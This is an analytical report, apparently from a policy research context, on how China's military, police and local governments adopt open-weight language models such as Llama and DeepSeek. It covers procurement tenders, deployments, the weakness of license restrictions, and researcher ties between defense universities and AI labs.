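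Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another chatbot based on the same LLaMA model. They used BLEU and ROUGE, which score an answer by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference answer. ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher, on scales that normally run to 100. These scores are weak evidence of whether an intelligence answer is correct, because an answer that names the wrong ship can still share nearly all its words with the right one. ChatBIT's higher scores are also unsurprising, because it was trained on military dialogues, while Vicuna was trained on general conversations that users had shared online.

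*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Sunny Cheung, Jamestown Foundation, 2024) gives two examples from the ChatBIT paper. ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory, while Vicuna got it wrong. ChatBIT also gave a fuller explanation of a technical term for evaluating weapons. Cheung concludes that ChatBIT "appears to be a powerful model", but this is too generous because the evidence is a small gain over one weak model and a couple of chosen examples.

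Reuters also reported that ChatBIT had outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as ChatGPT-4. The figure seems to come from LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), which claimed that Vicuna reached more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, not GPT-4. Vicuna's developers used GPT-4 as the judge and called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". ChatBIT's small advantage over Vicuna therefore does not show that it is close to GPT-4.

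Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or pieces of text, used to train most models. The comparison is accurate but slightly unfair, because ChatBIT was built on a LLaMA model already trained on about a trillion tokens, and fine-tuning normally uses far less data than the original training. Fine-tuning Vicuna cost only about $300. ChatBIT's poor testing is a better reason to doubt it than its small dataset.

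Nobody has shown that the PLA put ChatBIT into service. Its developers wrote that they would later explore using it for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. The case shows that PLA researchers could adapt a foreign company's model by 2024 with modest resources and no help from the company. The PLA and universities also cooperated on the work, as military-civil fusion is supposed to encourage, though no private AI developer took part.

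### Why license terms did not stop it

Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* has the same wording.

To enforce such a rule, Meta would first have to discover that someone had broken it. It receives no information from a model running on an isolated network, and a user can get a copy from someone other than Meta. In this case Meta could find out because the researchers published a paper, but it could not recall the files. The PLA never had permission to use the model, so Meta had none to withdraw. It could try to sue a Chinese military academy, probably in a Chinese court. Cheung calls such license terms "paper tigers". Haver adds that export controls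 are also hard to apply to models that anyone can download.

Llama's license terms may still deter a company with American customers or assets from building military products on the model, but they don't deter an organization that courts and sanctions cannot easily reach.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has tried a similar ban. Legaltech News' *Open Source Licensing* (2025) describes a DeepSeek license with restrictions "against any military use". Anyone who passed the model on had to include the restrictions in their own terms, according to the license text in ScanCode LicenseDB. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum notes that DeepSeek used this license for its V2 and V3 models. Legaltech News says it also covered R1, but R1's license file is the standard MIT license, which lets people use the software "without restriction". A PLA unit that runs R1 therefore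 does not break DeepSeek's terms. DeepSeek may have switched only to attract users with a familiar, simple license, so the change is poor evidence that it wanted to help the military.

Newer Chinese licenses focus more on money. Moonshot requires a separate agreement from large businesses that host Kimi K3 for others, and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, requires written permission for commercial use of its M2.7 model, according to the developer site BestHub. A PLA unit running a model for its own staff would not threaten either company's sales.

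### What military researchers use now

ChatBIT was one of several military projects that used Llama. Researchers at the state-owned Aviation Industry Corporation of China used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second AI system made quick tactical adjustments. Cheung reports that this raised the system's score in a simulation by about 25 to 31%, but that does not show it would work against a real radar. NORINCO researchers explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises.

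By mid-2025 military researchers and their suppliers were using a mixture of foreign and Chinese models. Haver concluded from PLA newspapers, academic papers, patents, procurement records and contractors' publicity that these very likely included foreign models from Meta, OpenAI and BigScience, an international research project, and Chinese models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Tsinghua and Alibaba. In December 2024 Geng Guotong, who co-wrote the ChatBIT paper, and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science applied for a patent on a system that writes Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. They mentioned Llama again, but also ChatGLM, Qwen and a model from the Chinese company Baichuan.

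Inventors may name a model in a patent application without having used it. Another application from the academy, for example, mentions Google DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, which DeepMind never released to the public. Haver also infers from a shipbuilding institute's request for an "OpenAI interface" that the institute was probably seeking OpenAI's technology. The phrase could instead describe a data format, since many other developers, including Moonshot, let customers connect to their models in the format OpenAI uses.

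The procurement records suggest that intelligence units were only beginning to buy these tools. Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content, but only three likely attempts to acquire it for intelligence work:

- In August 2024 the shipbuilding institute sought tools to process documents for scientific and technical intelligence.
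- In November 2024 a probable PLA buyer wanted a system to detect outbreaks of disease from online data.
- In April 2025 a military or defense-industry buyer wanted to collect, translate and analyze news and social media.

Another fifteen projects were too vague to classify, and the records leave out secret purchases.

Private integrators supply some of the tools. DataExa, the Xiamen company behind the Tianji military model, said in 2023 that the platform it used to develop Tianji included ChatGLM, Llama and BigScience's BLOOM. TRS, a data company, reported that it had built an open-source intelligence model on one of DeepSeek's models, and listed two PLA universities among the customers. If TRS used a DeepSeek model from 2024, it may have broken DeepSeek's ban on military use, but DeepSeek would have even less chance than Meta of enforcing a license against the PLA.

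DeepSeek was already the favorite by the spring of 2025. By late May, Haver had counted more than 150 references to it in military and defense-industry procurement documents, including repeat references to the same documents. Haver found significantly fewer references to ChatGLM or Qwen. In 2026 PLA units were also asking for Qwen and Kimi. They have little reason to choose Llama now that Chinese models are better and work with Huawei's chips.

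Haver thinks it is unclear how widely the PLA will use generative AI for intelligence, or how well it will work. Vendors have a motive to exaggerate. Models that must follow the Party's ideology could make biased intelligence worse, for example by reinforcing a tendency to assume the worst of foreign governments. The PLA could avoid some of this bias by fine-tuning a model differently, but only if its officers wanted less ideological answers.

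### What a download leaves out

A military that downloads a model doesn't get the developer's unreleased models or anything the developer removed before publishing. Moonshot says it removed hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A PLA cyber unit could try to restore the model's hacking skills by fine-tuning it on the unit's own examples. Moonshot's engineers might get better results, which is one reason a military with free downloads could still want to deal with a developer.

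The PLA can also learn little from the files about how to build the next model. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made K3.1 Pro by training K3 much more, by trial and error, in hundreds of subject areas. This required practice tasks, software to run them safely and checks on their quality. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Moonshot released a technical report and key training infrastructure along with K3. But engineers also learn a lot from failed experiments that never appear in a report, and for that knowledge the PLA would have to hire them or get their employer to cooperate.

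Updates are a smaller problem. Moonshot published K3 in late July 2026 and K3.1 Pro in early November. A unit that had adapted K3 could download the new version within minutes or hours, but it would have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing. If that took six months, the unit would always be using an old model. A developer's engineers could shorten the delay, but so could an experienced integrator.

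The most important thing a downloaded model lacks is military data, and the PLA's developers lack much of it too. CSET's researchers found that the PLA is missing many of the datasets it needs, such as classified images of military equipment and the electronic signatures of radars, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science complained in 2023 that they had too little text to train defense-intelligence models and that state secrets were hard to use for this purpose.

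### Whether developers still publish their best models

Moonshot was still publishing its models' weights in late 2026. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model, released on October 23, scored 55 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro through its own services, then published the weights about two weeks later. It had published K3's weights ten days after that model's launch. The PLA could therefore download both models less than a month after Moonshot began selling access to them.

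Alibaba has been less consistent. It kept its Qwen 3.6-Plus model closed earlier in 2026, according to BestHub. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Yiyi Zhang, Global Times, 2026) reports that in August the company launched Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model at the time, and promised to publish the weights the following week. Alibaba also planned to publish a version with 27 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, that model would need about 13.5 GB of memory for its weights and could run on a gaming computer, which suits the PLA's interest in small models for frontline units.

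Chinese developers have commercial reasons to keep publishing their models' weights. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after launching K3 because it ran out of computing power. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, so it can spread further than Moonshot's own chips would allow. That reason would weaken if Moonshot got enough chips to serve everyone itself.

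If developers stopped publishing models, or Beijing told them to stop, the PLA would keep every model it had already downloaded. K3.1 Pro would still translate documents and write reports as well as it does now. Losing access to new models would matter most where the PLA competes directly with an opponent's AI, such as in finding software flaws before the other side fixes them, because a year-old model might miss flaws that a new one finds.

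## DeepSeek in the military, the police and government

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. By the end of March, an arms maker, several military hospitals and dozens of local governments had reportedly begun using the company's models. Press reports tend to call all of this "deployment", but some projects are much further along than others. A proposal is only a suggestion that a model could do some job. A research paper or patent describes a design, which its inventors may have tested themselves. A tender is a request to buy a system, a pilot is a trial of one, and a deployment means that staff use it in their ordinary work. Most of the public evidence about the PLA consists of tenders and papers, plus a few deployments far from combat. The police have mostly pilots, and city governments have the most deployments.

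### What the PLA has asked for

In an October 2025 study, Cheung and Lau examined six months of notices on the PLA's procurement platform and found dozens that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, or roughly 4.5 million in six months, so even a hundred DeepSeek notices would be only one in 45,000. Armies mostly buy ordinary things, so that ratio is a poor measure of the PLA's interest in AI, and a comparison with rival models is more useful. *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, a Reuters investigation from the same month, counted a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The two counts are not fully independent, because Jamestown gave Reuters Cheung and Lau's study before publication, and Reuters could not verify all the tenders in that study.

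Private integrators won most of the DeepSeek contracts. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, which the PLA later banned for a year. Cheung and Lau report that its defense contracts, worth tens of millions of yuan, were all for AI hardware. So a "DeepSeek contract" can be mostly a purchase of servers with a free model installed. Cheung and Lau infer from 100 Trust's success that traditional suppliers could not meet the demand, but the company may just have offered a lower price or faster delivery.

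Two later sources describe individual requests: McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026) and the House committees' report of November 2026, which IANS summarizes.

| Date | What the PLA asked for | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A range for cyber training, with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" | DeepSeek and others |
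| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for modeling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| May 2026 | Software and AI agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |

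McFaul and Bresnick also found requests to use DeepSeek for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and for "psychological attack" and propaganda. They write at one point that their findings show the PLA "deploying" these models, but the documents are all tenders, and they acknowledge elsewhere that such documents don't support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

The cyber range has attracted the most attention in Washington. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee cite a notice dated July 10 that uses the same two phrases about attack and penetration, so the PLA may have advertised the same project more than once. The committees do not identify a live operation in which the PLA used DeepSeek. Such an operation would be technically possible, since they cite public reports that someone broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 with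 a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

The size of the May 2025 chip request suggests the laboratory wanted to do more than run the models. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory in total. Running both models at 16 bits per parameter takes only about 204 GB, while fully fine-tuning the larger one takes about 1,120 GB. The laboratory may have planned to fine-tune a model on its own data, though it could also have wanted the chips for other simulations.

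By 2026 some units were listing several model families in one request. This may mean that DeepSeek has lost some of its lead, but the committees were also investigating American companies that use Qwen and other Chinese models, so they had a reason to pick out notices that name those families. The published descriptions give no version numbers, so it is unclear whether units have moved from R1 to newer DeepSeek models. A unit that can run any of four families depends very little on any one developer, and could switch to Qwen if DeepSeek stopped publishing its models.

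### Huawei and Nvidia chips

Sunny Cheung told Reuters that in 2025 the PLA made more use of contractors that claim to rely entirely on Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's AI chips. Reuters could not confirm this, and the patents it reviewed show that military researchers still used American chips. Over two years, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the Seven Sons filed 35 patent applications that mention Nvidia's A100 and 15 AI-related applications that mention Huawei's Ascend.

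Cheung could still be right. Patents describe research, and a university may be using chips it bought before the United States banned A100 exports in September 2022. Integrators such as 100 Trust deliver new systems, for which Huawei chips are easier to get. But some PLA units are still trying to buy American chips. McFaul and Bresnick refer to hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, alongside many documents that require Chinese technology.

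The choice of chip has little effect on whether the PLA needs DeepSeek's help. Running the model on Huawei's hardware requires adapting its software, but Huawei has a strong incentive to do that work itself because it wants to sell chips.

### Drones, vehicles and battle planning

The most dramatic reports about DeepSeek concern weapons, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for office software. In February 2025 NORINCO unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that it said was powered by DeepSeek and could do combat-support work by itself at 50 kilometers per hour. The Independent's *China reportedly using DeepSeek AI model to support its military* reports that Landship, a Chongqing firm that makes self-driving systems, installed the model. The vehicle appeared at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi only weeks after R1's release, so Landship had little time to test the model in it. R1 processes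 only text, so other software must have interpreted the camera images. The P60 is best described as a prototype, and nobody has shown that the PLA uses it.

Landship also published a white paper promoting its services, in which it claimed that its technology could quickly identify targets in satellite images and coordinate with radars and aircraft to act on them.

Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would have needed 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the figures are strange. The planners would have about 17 seconds for each scenario, hardly enough time to read a description of the terrain. The system would have to assess more than 200 scenarios per second. A large language model would need a lot of hardware to write analyses that quickly, so ordinary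 simulation software probably produced most of the assessments.

Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons, applied for a patent on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to target other drones and light aircraft. Two dozen of the tenders and patents that Reuters saw involve drones that recognize targets or fly in formation, but Reuters doesn't report how many use DeepSeek. The robot dogs in its headline come from a PLA tender for machines that would scout together and clear explosives. The PLA issued that tender in November 2024, two months before R1 came out. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had fulfilled the tender, or whether all the products in its report had been built.

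### The debate inside the PLA

Cheung and Lau also found both enthusiasm and doubt about DeepSeek in PLA writings. Supporters see it as a base for a larger system that would link sensors, intelligence and command. They like that it can run on Chinese chips less advanced than Nvidia's best. Electronic warfare specialists at the National University of Defense Technology expect it to combine radar, satellite and drone data so that commanders can respond to enemy signals much faster.

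Some of the supporters' figures are doubtful. One paper from the university claims that training DeepSeek's model takes about 40% less energy than training a system in GPT-4's class. Another study puts DeepSeek at one-eighth the size of GPT-4 and concludes that it can run on drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or energy use. DeepSeek also pays for the training energy, so the PLA saves nothing on it when it downloads the finished model. The full R1 needs a large server, so the claim about drones makes sense only for the much smaller models that DeepSeek released alongside it.

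Experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy also object that R1 is too large for small autonomous vehicles. Cheung and Lau report that the alternative, V3, reasons less well and sometimes gives unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. They call V3 more compact, but the two models have the same number of parameters. R1 is slower than V3 mainly because it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

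Defense research institutes found that response times fluctuated and that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain. They also complained that the test samples were too small to give statistical confidence. This is the most damaging criticism because it also applies to the favorable results. Even the institutions that support DeepSeek first want the PLA to confirm the claimed advantages through its own testing.

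Other analysts fear that open-source software could expose code, leak data or let an enemy manipulate the system. The model's supporters propose extra verification, watermarks and stronger login checks. An isolated network would prevent most leaks, but none of the proposed measures would stop the American military from downloading the same weights and searching for inputs that make the model fail. Fine-tuning would help only partly, because an adapted model probably keeps many of the original's weaknesses. A model that its developer had never published would be much harder to study in advance. The PLA therefore has a security reason to want unreleased models, even if they perform no better.

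### What the military already uses

The best evidence of actual military use comes from hospitals. In March 2025 the general hospital of the PLA's Central Theater Command said it had authorized the use of a DeepSeek model, R1-70B, to suggest treatment plans to doctors, with all data kept on local servers. The Independent reported that the PLA's general hospital in Beijing had built DeepSeek into its electronic medical records. Both count as deployments, although the evidence comes from the hospitals' own statements and state media. The House committees cite a later notice, apparently from July 2026, for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write and check medical records.

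R1-70B is small enough for a hospital to run on two data-center chips. PLA authors praise DeepSeek for giving China "algorithmic sovereignty", but DeepSeek made this version by fine-tuning an American model, Meta's Llama, on answers generated by R1.

Other early uses were also far from combat. Business Today's *How China's DeepSeek AI is transforming military healthcare* (2025) describes exercise plans and help with anxiety for soldiers, apparently in the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, mentions a manual from Nanjing's defense mobilization office on using DeepSeek to plan emergency evacuations. The manual is closer to a proposal, because it doesn't show that anyone has planned an evacuation this way. Bresnick told the South China Morning Post that hospitals and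 training programs give the PLA a "controlled environment for experimentation" before it tries riskier uses.

A hospital in any country could have downloaded the same model in the same week, so FDD gives military-civil fusion too much credit when it presents these uses as a success for the policy.

Weapons designers use DeepSeek too. A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, told Chinese media in 2025 that the team was using it in aeronautical research. The team probably uses it much as engineers at civilian companies do, and this doesn't mean DeepSeek designs aircraft.

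The evidence closest to combat comes from vendors. Haver's study for Recorded Future (2025) reports that the data company TRS, a PLA supplier, used R1 to build a model that is supposed to simulate wars and predict how crises might escalate. TRS announced it in March 2025, about two months after R1's release. DataExa's military model can also work with DeepSeek, which is one of several options. According to China Technosphere, a PLA theater command uses the DataExa model to organize ammunition transport, and a defense academy uses it to plan missions against targets that must be hit quickly. If that is accurate, a combat command has deployed the ammunition system, though its version may not include DeepSeek.

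### Case files and camera networks

In March 2025, China Brief's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* found no evidence that the state was using DeepSeek for surveillance or repression. By October, Cheung and Lau, writing in the same publication, could cite several Chinese articles on police use. Police were testing DeepSeek to combine case data, write incident reports and advise officers on the street. Some of the articles also discuss adding it to video surveillance to analyze faces, vehicles and crowds.

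Cheung and Lau judge that most of these applications are still pilots, and that police use DeepSeek mostly for drafting documents and other basic tasks. This is plausible, but for the second point they cite a 2024 book. The book can show that Chinese policing relies on large numbers of people, but it predates R1 and so isn't evidence of how officers use DeepSeek.

*China* (2025), a survey of AI in criminal justice by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, describes more ambitious systems. Police use DeepSeek and similar models to link related cases, track suspects, find fraud rings and check case files for missing evidence or misapplied law. Police in Yunnan built a model on DeepSeek that predicts risks from past incidents, people's movements and the locations of important sites, and they adjust their patrols accordingly. Police in Hubei feed theirs citizens' complaints, incident reports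 and case files.

These appear to be working systems, at least locally, but the survey gives no independent measure of how well they perform. Its example from Yunnan is a forecast of more thefts around a shopping district during major holidays, which an experienced officer could have made without a computer. The databases could matter more than the predictions, because a language model makes them much easier to search. Police in Zhejiang had already collected more than 600 categories of data by 2019, including medical records and hotel stays.

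More recent evidence concerns language models in general. According to AI Directory's summary of a 2026 Financial Times investigation, local governments are upgrading camera networks so that police can search video by typing a description. The Financial Times reviewed more than a dozen procurement documents, so this is better evidence than police journals, but the summary doesn't mention DeepSeek. *The party's AI* (2025), by the Australian think tank ASPI, also reports that the Party uses language models to automate censorship and improve surveillance. None of these accounts shows what the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, does with DeepSeek.

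### City governments

Local governments adopted DeepSeek fastest. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, put R1 on its government network in early February 2025 and made it available to every department, according to Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work*. By early March, a Chinese technology think tank counted 72 provincial and city governments that had "fully deployed" DeepSeek. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that China's leaders, apparently surprised by the success of Chinese developers, encouraged local governments to speed up the use of AI.

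These systems mostly do routine work. China Brief describes an assistant in Beijing, which promoters call an "AI civil servant", that helps people register businesses and fill in forms. Guiyang started with a chatbot for questions about city services, a complaints hotline and an emergency dispatch system that can recommend first aid. Shenzhen trained its staff to use DeepSeek and assured residents that human staff would still be available around the clock. The systems were in use, but "fully deployed" overstates how established they were after a few weeks. Many places also lacked the computing power to do much more.

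In October 2025 the central government tried to impose some order with the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), written with the state planning commission. The guidelines list 13 uses, from answering the public's questions to helping with law enforcement and disaster warnings. They limit models to a "supportive" role, require departments to guard against invented answers, and forbid putting state secrets at risk. They also warn against the "blind pursuit of technological leadership" and redundant systems, which suggests that some early deployments were mostly for show.

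Under the guidelines, counties should in principle use the models and computing power of the government above them instead of building their own. For common tasks such as drafting documents, departments should use only products that the developer or vendor has registered with the regulator. The guidelines don't recommend DeepSeek or any other supplier. If provinces follow them, a few large provincial platforms will replace many small local ones. A province running a model for every county below it has more reason to pay for a developer's support than a single district does, so DeepSeek might gain direct government customers this way before it has any in the PLA.

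### Whether DeepSeek took part

Where these accounts identify who built a system, it was an integrator, a university, a state-owned company or the user's own staff. None of the accounts describes DeepSeek's employees installing or adapting a model for the PLA or the police. The US State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, an allegation examined in a later section.

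The known projects needed only DeepSeek's publicly released files, so integrators and users probably did most of this work without the company's help. Secret projects might involve DeepSeek more, because its engineers could be more useful there.

The most useful document for any one system would be the acceptance report that the buyer and contractor complete on delivery, with its technical annexes. These should record the exact model, who installed it and any test results, so they could also show whether a tender had led to a deployment. A subcontract or support agreement with DeepSeek would establish whether and how the company had helped.

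As a second check, investigators with a copy of an installed model could compare its parameters with DeepSeek's public releases. Fine-tuning usually leaves the parameters close to the originals, so they could still recognize a downloaded model. If the model resembled no public release but investigators could show that DeepSeek's engineers had trained it, the PLA would have received something it could not have downloaded. Outsiders are unlikely to get a copy from the PLA. A provincial government's contract would be easier to find, and it could at least show whether DeepSeek sells its engineers' time to the Chinese state.

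## Movement of researchers between military-linked universities and private labs

The PLA might try to hire researchers from China's private AI labs to get know-how that the labs do not publish. Nearly all the documented movement between military-linked universities and these labs is into the labs, and it mainly shows where their staff trained. Movement out of the labs would matter more to the PLA, but there is little public evidence of it.

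### How people carry knowledge

| Route | What the private lab gains | What the PLA could gain |
|---|---|---|
| The lab hires a graduate | The graduate's training | Usually nothing, and it loses a possible recruit |
| The lab hires someone from a defense institute | Experience with military problems | A supplier that understands its needs |
| The lab and a university share a laboratory | Research, students and public money | Shared results, if the university also works for the PLA |
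| Lab and military researchers write a paper together | Ideas and data | Methods, including some that the paper omits |
| A professor founds a company | The professor's research and students | A contact it may already know |
| An engineer leaves for a military institute | Nothing | Unpublished know-how |

Founders with defense experience are easiest to find among the PLA's smaller suppliers. The founder of the drone maker Sichuan Tengden, for example, came from a state-owned aircraft design institute. The best-known founders of frontier AI developers have other backgrounds. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng came from finance, and the founders of Moonshot and Zhipu came from university research.

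### The universities

The Seven Sons of National Defense are Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. China's industry ministry runs all seven. *The Seven Sons of National Defense*, Murphy's paper for the Harvard Kennedy School, places them between military academies and typical civilian universities. They do a lot of defense research and win PLA contracts, but they also train many civilian engineers.

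The PLA runs the National University of Defense Technology. Cheung and Lau describe work on DeepSeek's models by the university's researchers, who could do it without hiring anyone from the company.

Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong are civilian universities that also do defense work. In 2018 You Zheng, a Tsinghua vice president, said the university had "closely integrated" military-civil fusion with the national AI strategy and had taken on work for the Central Military Commission's science and technology arm, according to the Washington Examiner's *This university wants to use AI to boost China's military* (2024).

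In September 2025, ASPI expanded its China Defence Universities Tracker database to more than 180 institutions, including nearly 100 civilian universities and 50 institutions that belong to the PLA. ASPI found that dozens of top universities had deepened their research partnerships with state-owned arms makers, and it updated its risk ratings accordingly. It also found new campus research centers, sponsored by leading technology companies, that quickly pass university research to those companies.

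CSET's *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce* concludes that the vast majority of China's civilian universities have some connection to the defense industry. If so, degrees from defense-linked universities do little to distinguish a company's staff, because most of its competitors' staff have them too.

The same study has better evidence on where graduates go. The researchers examined 2019 employment data from 45 elite universities and found that state-owned defense companies had directly hired 6,000 graduates from 29 of those universities. Three-quarters of these recruits came from the Seven Sons. The companies hired far more people with advanced degrees than with bachelor's degrees.

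The three-quarters figure is the share of defense recruits who attended the Seven Sons, not the share of Seven Sons graduates who went into defense. Three-quarters of the 6,000 recruits is 4,500 people, or about 640 per university. That would be half of the year's graduates only if the seven universities together produced 9,000, and they produce many more. Most of their graduates must therefore have done something else, although the figure leaves out anyone who joined the PLA itself or moved to a defense company later.

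### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examines the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers, using OpenAlex, an open catalog that records the institutions under which researchers have published. OpenAlex had profiles for 211 of them and affiliations for 201. Of those 201, 111 had been affiliated only with Chinese institutions, and 49 had been affiliated with an American one at some point.

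A Hoover Institution update in June 2026 added DeepSeek's next two papers, raising the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, down slightly from 55.2% before the update.

Both studies are about whether the United States can attract and keep talent, and neither measures military ties. The most relevant result is that 53 authors had been at the Chinese Academy of Sciences or one of its 153 affiliated institutions. Peking University came next with 21, followed by Tsinghua with 16. Some of the academy's institutes supply the PLA, and ASPI now includes the academy in its tracker. But the academy is the world's largest scientific research institution, so a connection to one of its branches is very weak evidence of military work.

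OpenAlex also seems to have confused some of the authors with other people of the same name. Zegart and Johnston describe Liang Wenfeng as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although Liang earned both degrees at Zhejiang University and then built a hedge fund in China. They also say Zhenda Xie spent eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, an optics society. Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek and AI Innovation*, searched for researchers' online biographies and found that Xie had studied only in China. The American institutions in the Hoover data include a cancer center and a fuel-cell company, which are unlikely places for such a small group of language-model researchers to have worked.

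These errors probably do not undermine the main finding. Confusing researchers who share a name tends to add foreign affiliations, so the true share of authors who never left China may be higher than reported. The errors are much more serious for claims about individuals, because a false match could just as easily link someone to a PLA university they never attended or worked at.

Allen's method is more reliable for each person but covers fewer people. The sample is 31 DeepSeek researchers who were either core contributors to the company's papers or marked in those papers as having left. Allen found educational information for 22 of them.

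| Universities | Undergraduate degrees | Graduate degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Sons | 5 | 1 |
| Peking University | 4 | 9 |
| Tsinghua University | 0 | 4 |
| Other Chinese universities | 9 | 7 |
| Foreign universities | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 23 |

Five of the undergraduate degrees came from the Seven Sons, three of them from Beihang. Only one graduate degree did, also from Beihang. Graduate degrees are a better clue to military research than undergraduate degrees, because most students join a professor's projects in graduate school. The sample is small, however, and people who have done secret work are less likely to have put their biographies online.

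### From a degree to a military tie

A Beihang degree on a DeepSeek researcher's résumé is evidence of a military tie only if such degrees are more common at companies that help the PLA than at similar companies that do not. None of these studies makes that comparison. A fair one would measure the share of Seven Sons graduates among staff at DeepSeek, at some known PLA suppliers, and at Chinese companies that make games or shopping apps.

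It can be badly wrong to infer that an organization works for the PLA from its ties to military-linked universities. American organizations have such ties too, and few people would take them as a sign that OpenAI or the University of Texas works for the PLA. The Washington Examiner reports that OpenAI has hired dozens of Tsinghua graduates since the university announced its plans for military AI. Allen found that two professors who had advised DeepSeek researchers, one at the University of Texas at Austin and one at the University of California, San Diego, had studied at Beihang, and that the San Diego professor has a doctorate from there. CSET reports that 13 American technology companies set up training programs with the Seven Sons in 2018 and 2019.

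A student's adviser is somewhat more informative than a degree, because it can show what the student worked on. *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns* (Brazil, 2025) examines Xiang Zhiyu, who appears to have first taught Liang Wenfeng AI at Zhejiang University. Most of Xiang's work is on civilian problems such as recognizing pedestrians and stop lights, but Xiang has also published papers or patents on drone swarms, tracking ground targets from the air, and driving where an enemy has disabled GPS.

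In 2011, Liang and Xiang co-wrote a paper on following a target with a camera that can turn and zoom, as many security cameras do. In computer vision, a "target" is whatever the camera is following. The paper shows that Liang learned from someone who also did military research, but it reveals little about the language-model company Liang founded 12 years later.

*DeepSeek's Deception*, a report by Exiger, a company that sells risk-screening software, states that DeepSeek-affiliated researchers have worked on 396 PLA-funded AI projects. If that is right, contact with military-funded research is much more common among them than their degrees suggest. But the summary of the report's findings does not give the projects' dates or the number of researchers involved, or explain how Exiger told people with the same name apart.

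The researchers' histories do not support the further claim in the report's subtitle that the military "funded DeepSeek's AI research". A PLA grant that paid for a student's project in 2019 could not have gone to DeepSeek, which did not yet exist. The same analysis also linked the researchers to more than 40 American universities and companies, but those links do not show that the institutions funded DeepSeek. A list of the projects with names and dates would show how many began after the researchers joined the company.

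State funding is much broader than military funding. An academic quoted in Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* points out that many of DeepSeek's staff had worked on national AI projects at Tsinghua and Peking University, but graduate students in many countries work on government grants.

### Professors who found companies

Tsinghua's links with the frontier developers are unusually close. Sina's *中国AI，一条没断过的清华血脉* (2026) notes that the founders of Moonshot and Zhipu, and founders of two other model developers, Baichuan and ModelBest, are all Tsinghua professors or former students. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin joined the laboratory of Tang Jie, later a founder of Zhipu, in his second year of college. iFeng's *11年前清华一场答辩刷屏* (2026) recounts that Tang recommended Yang for a top university scholarship a few years later. Moonshot and Zhipu, two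 of China's four best-known frontier developers, therefore grew partly out of one university laboratory.

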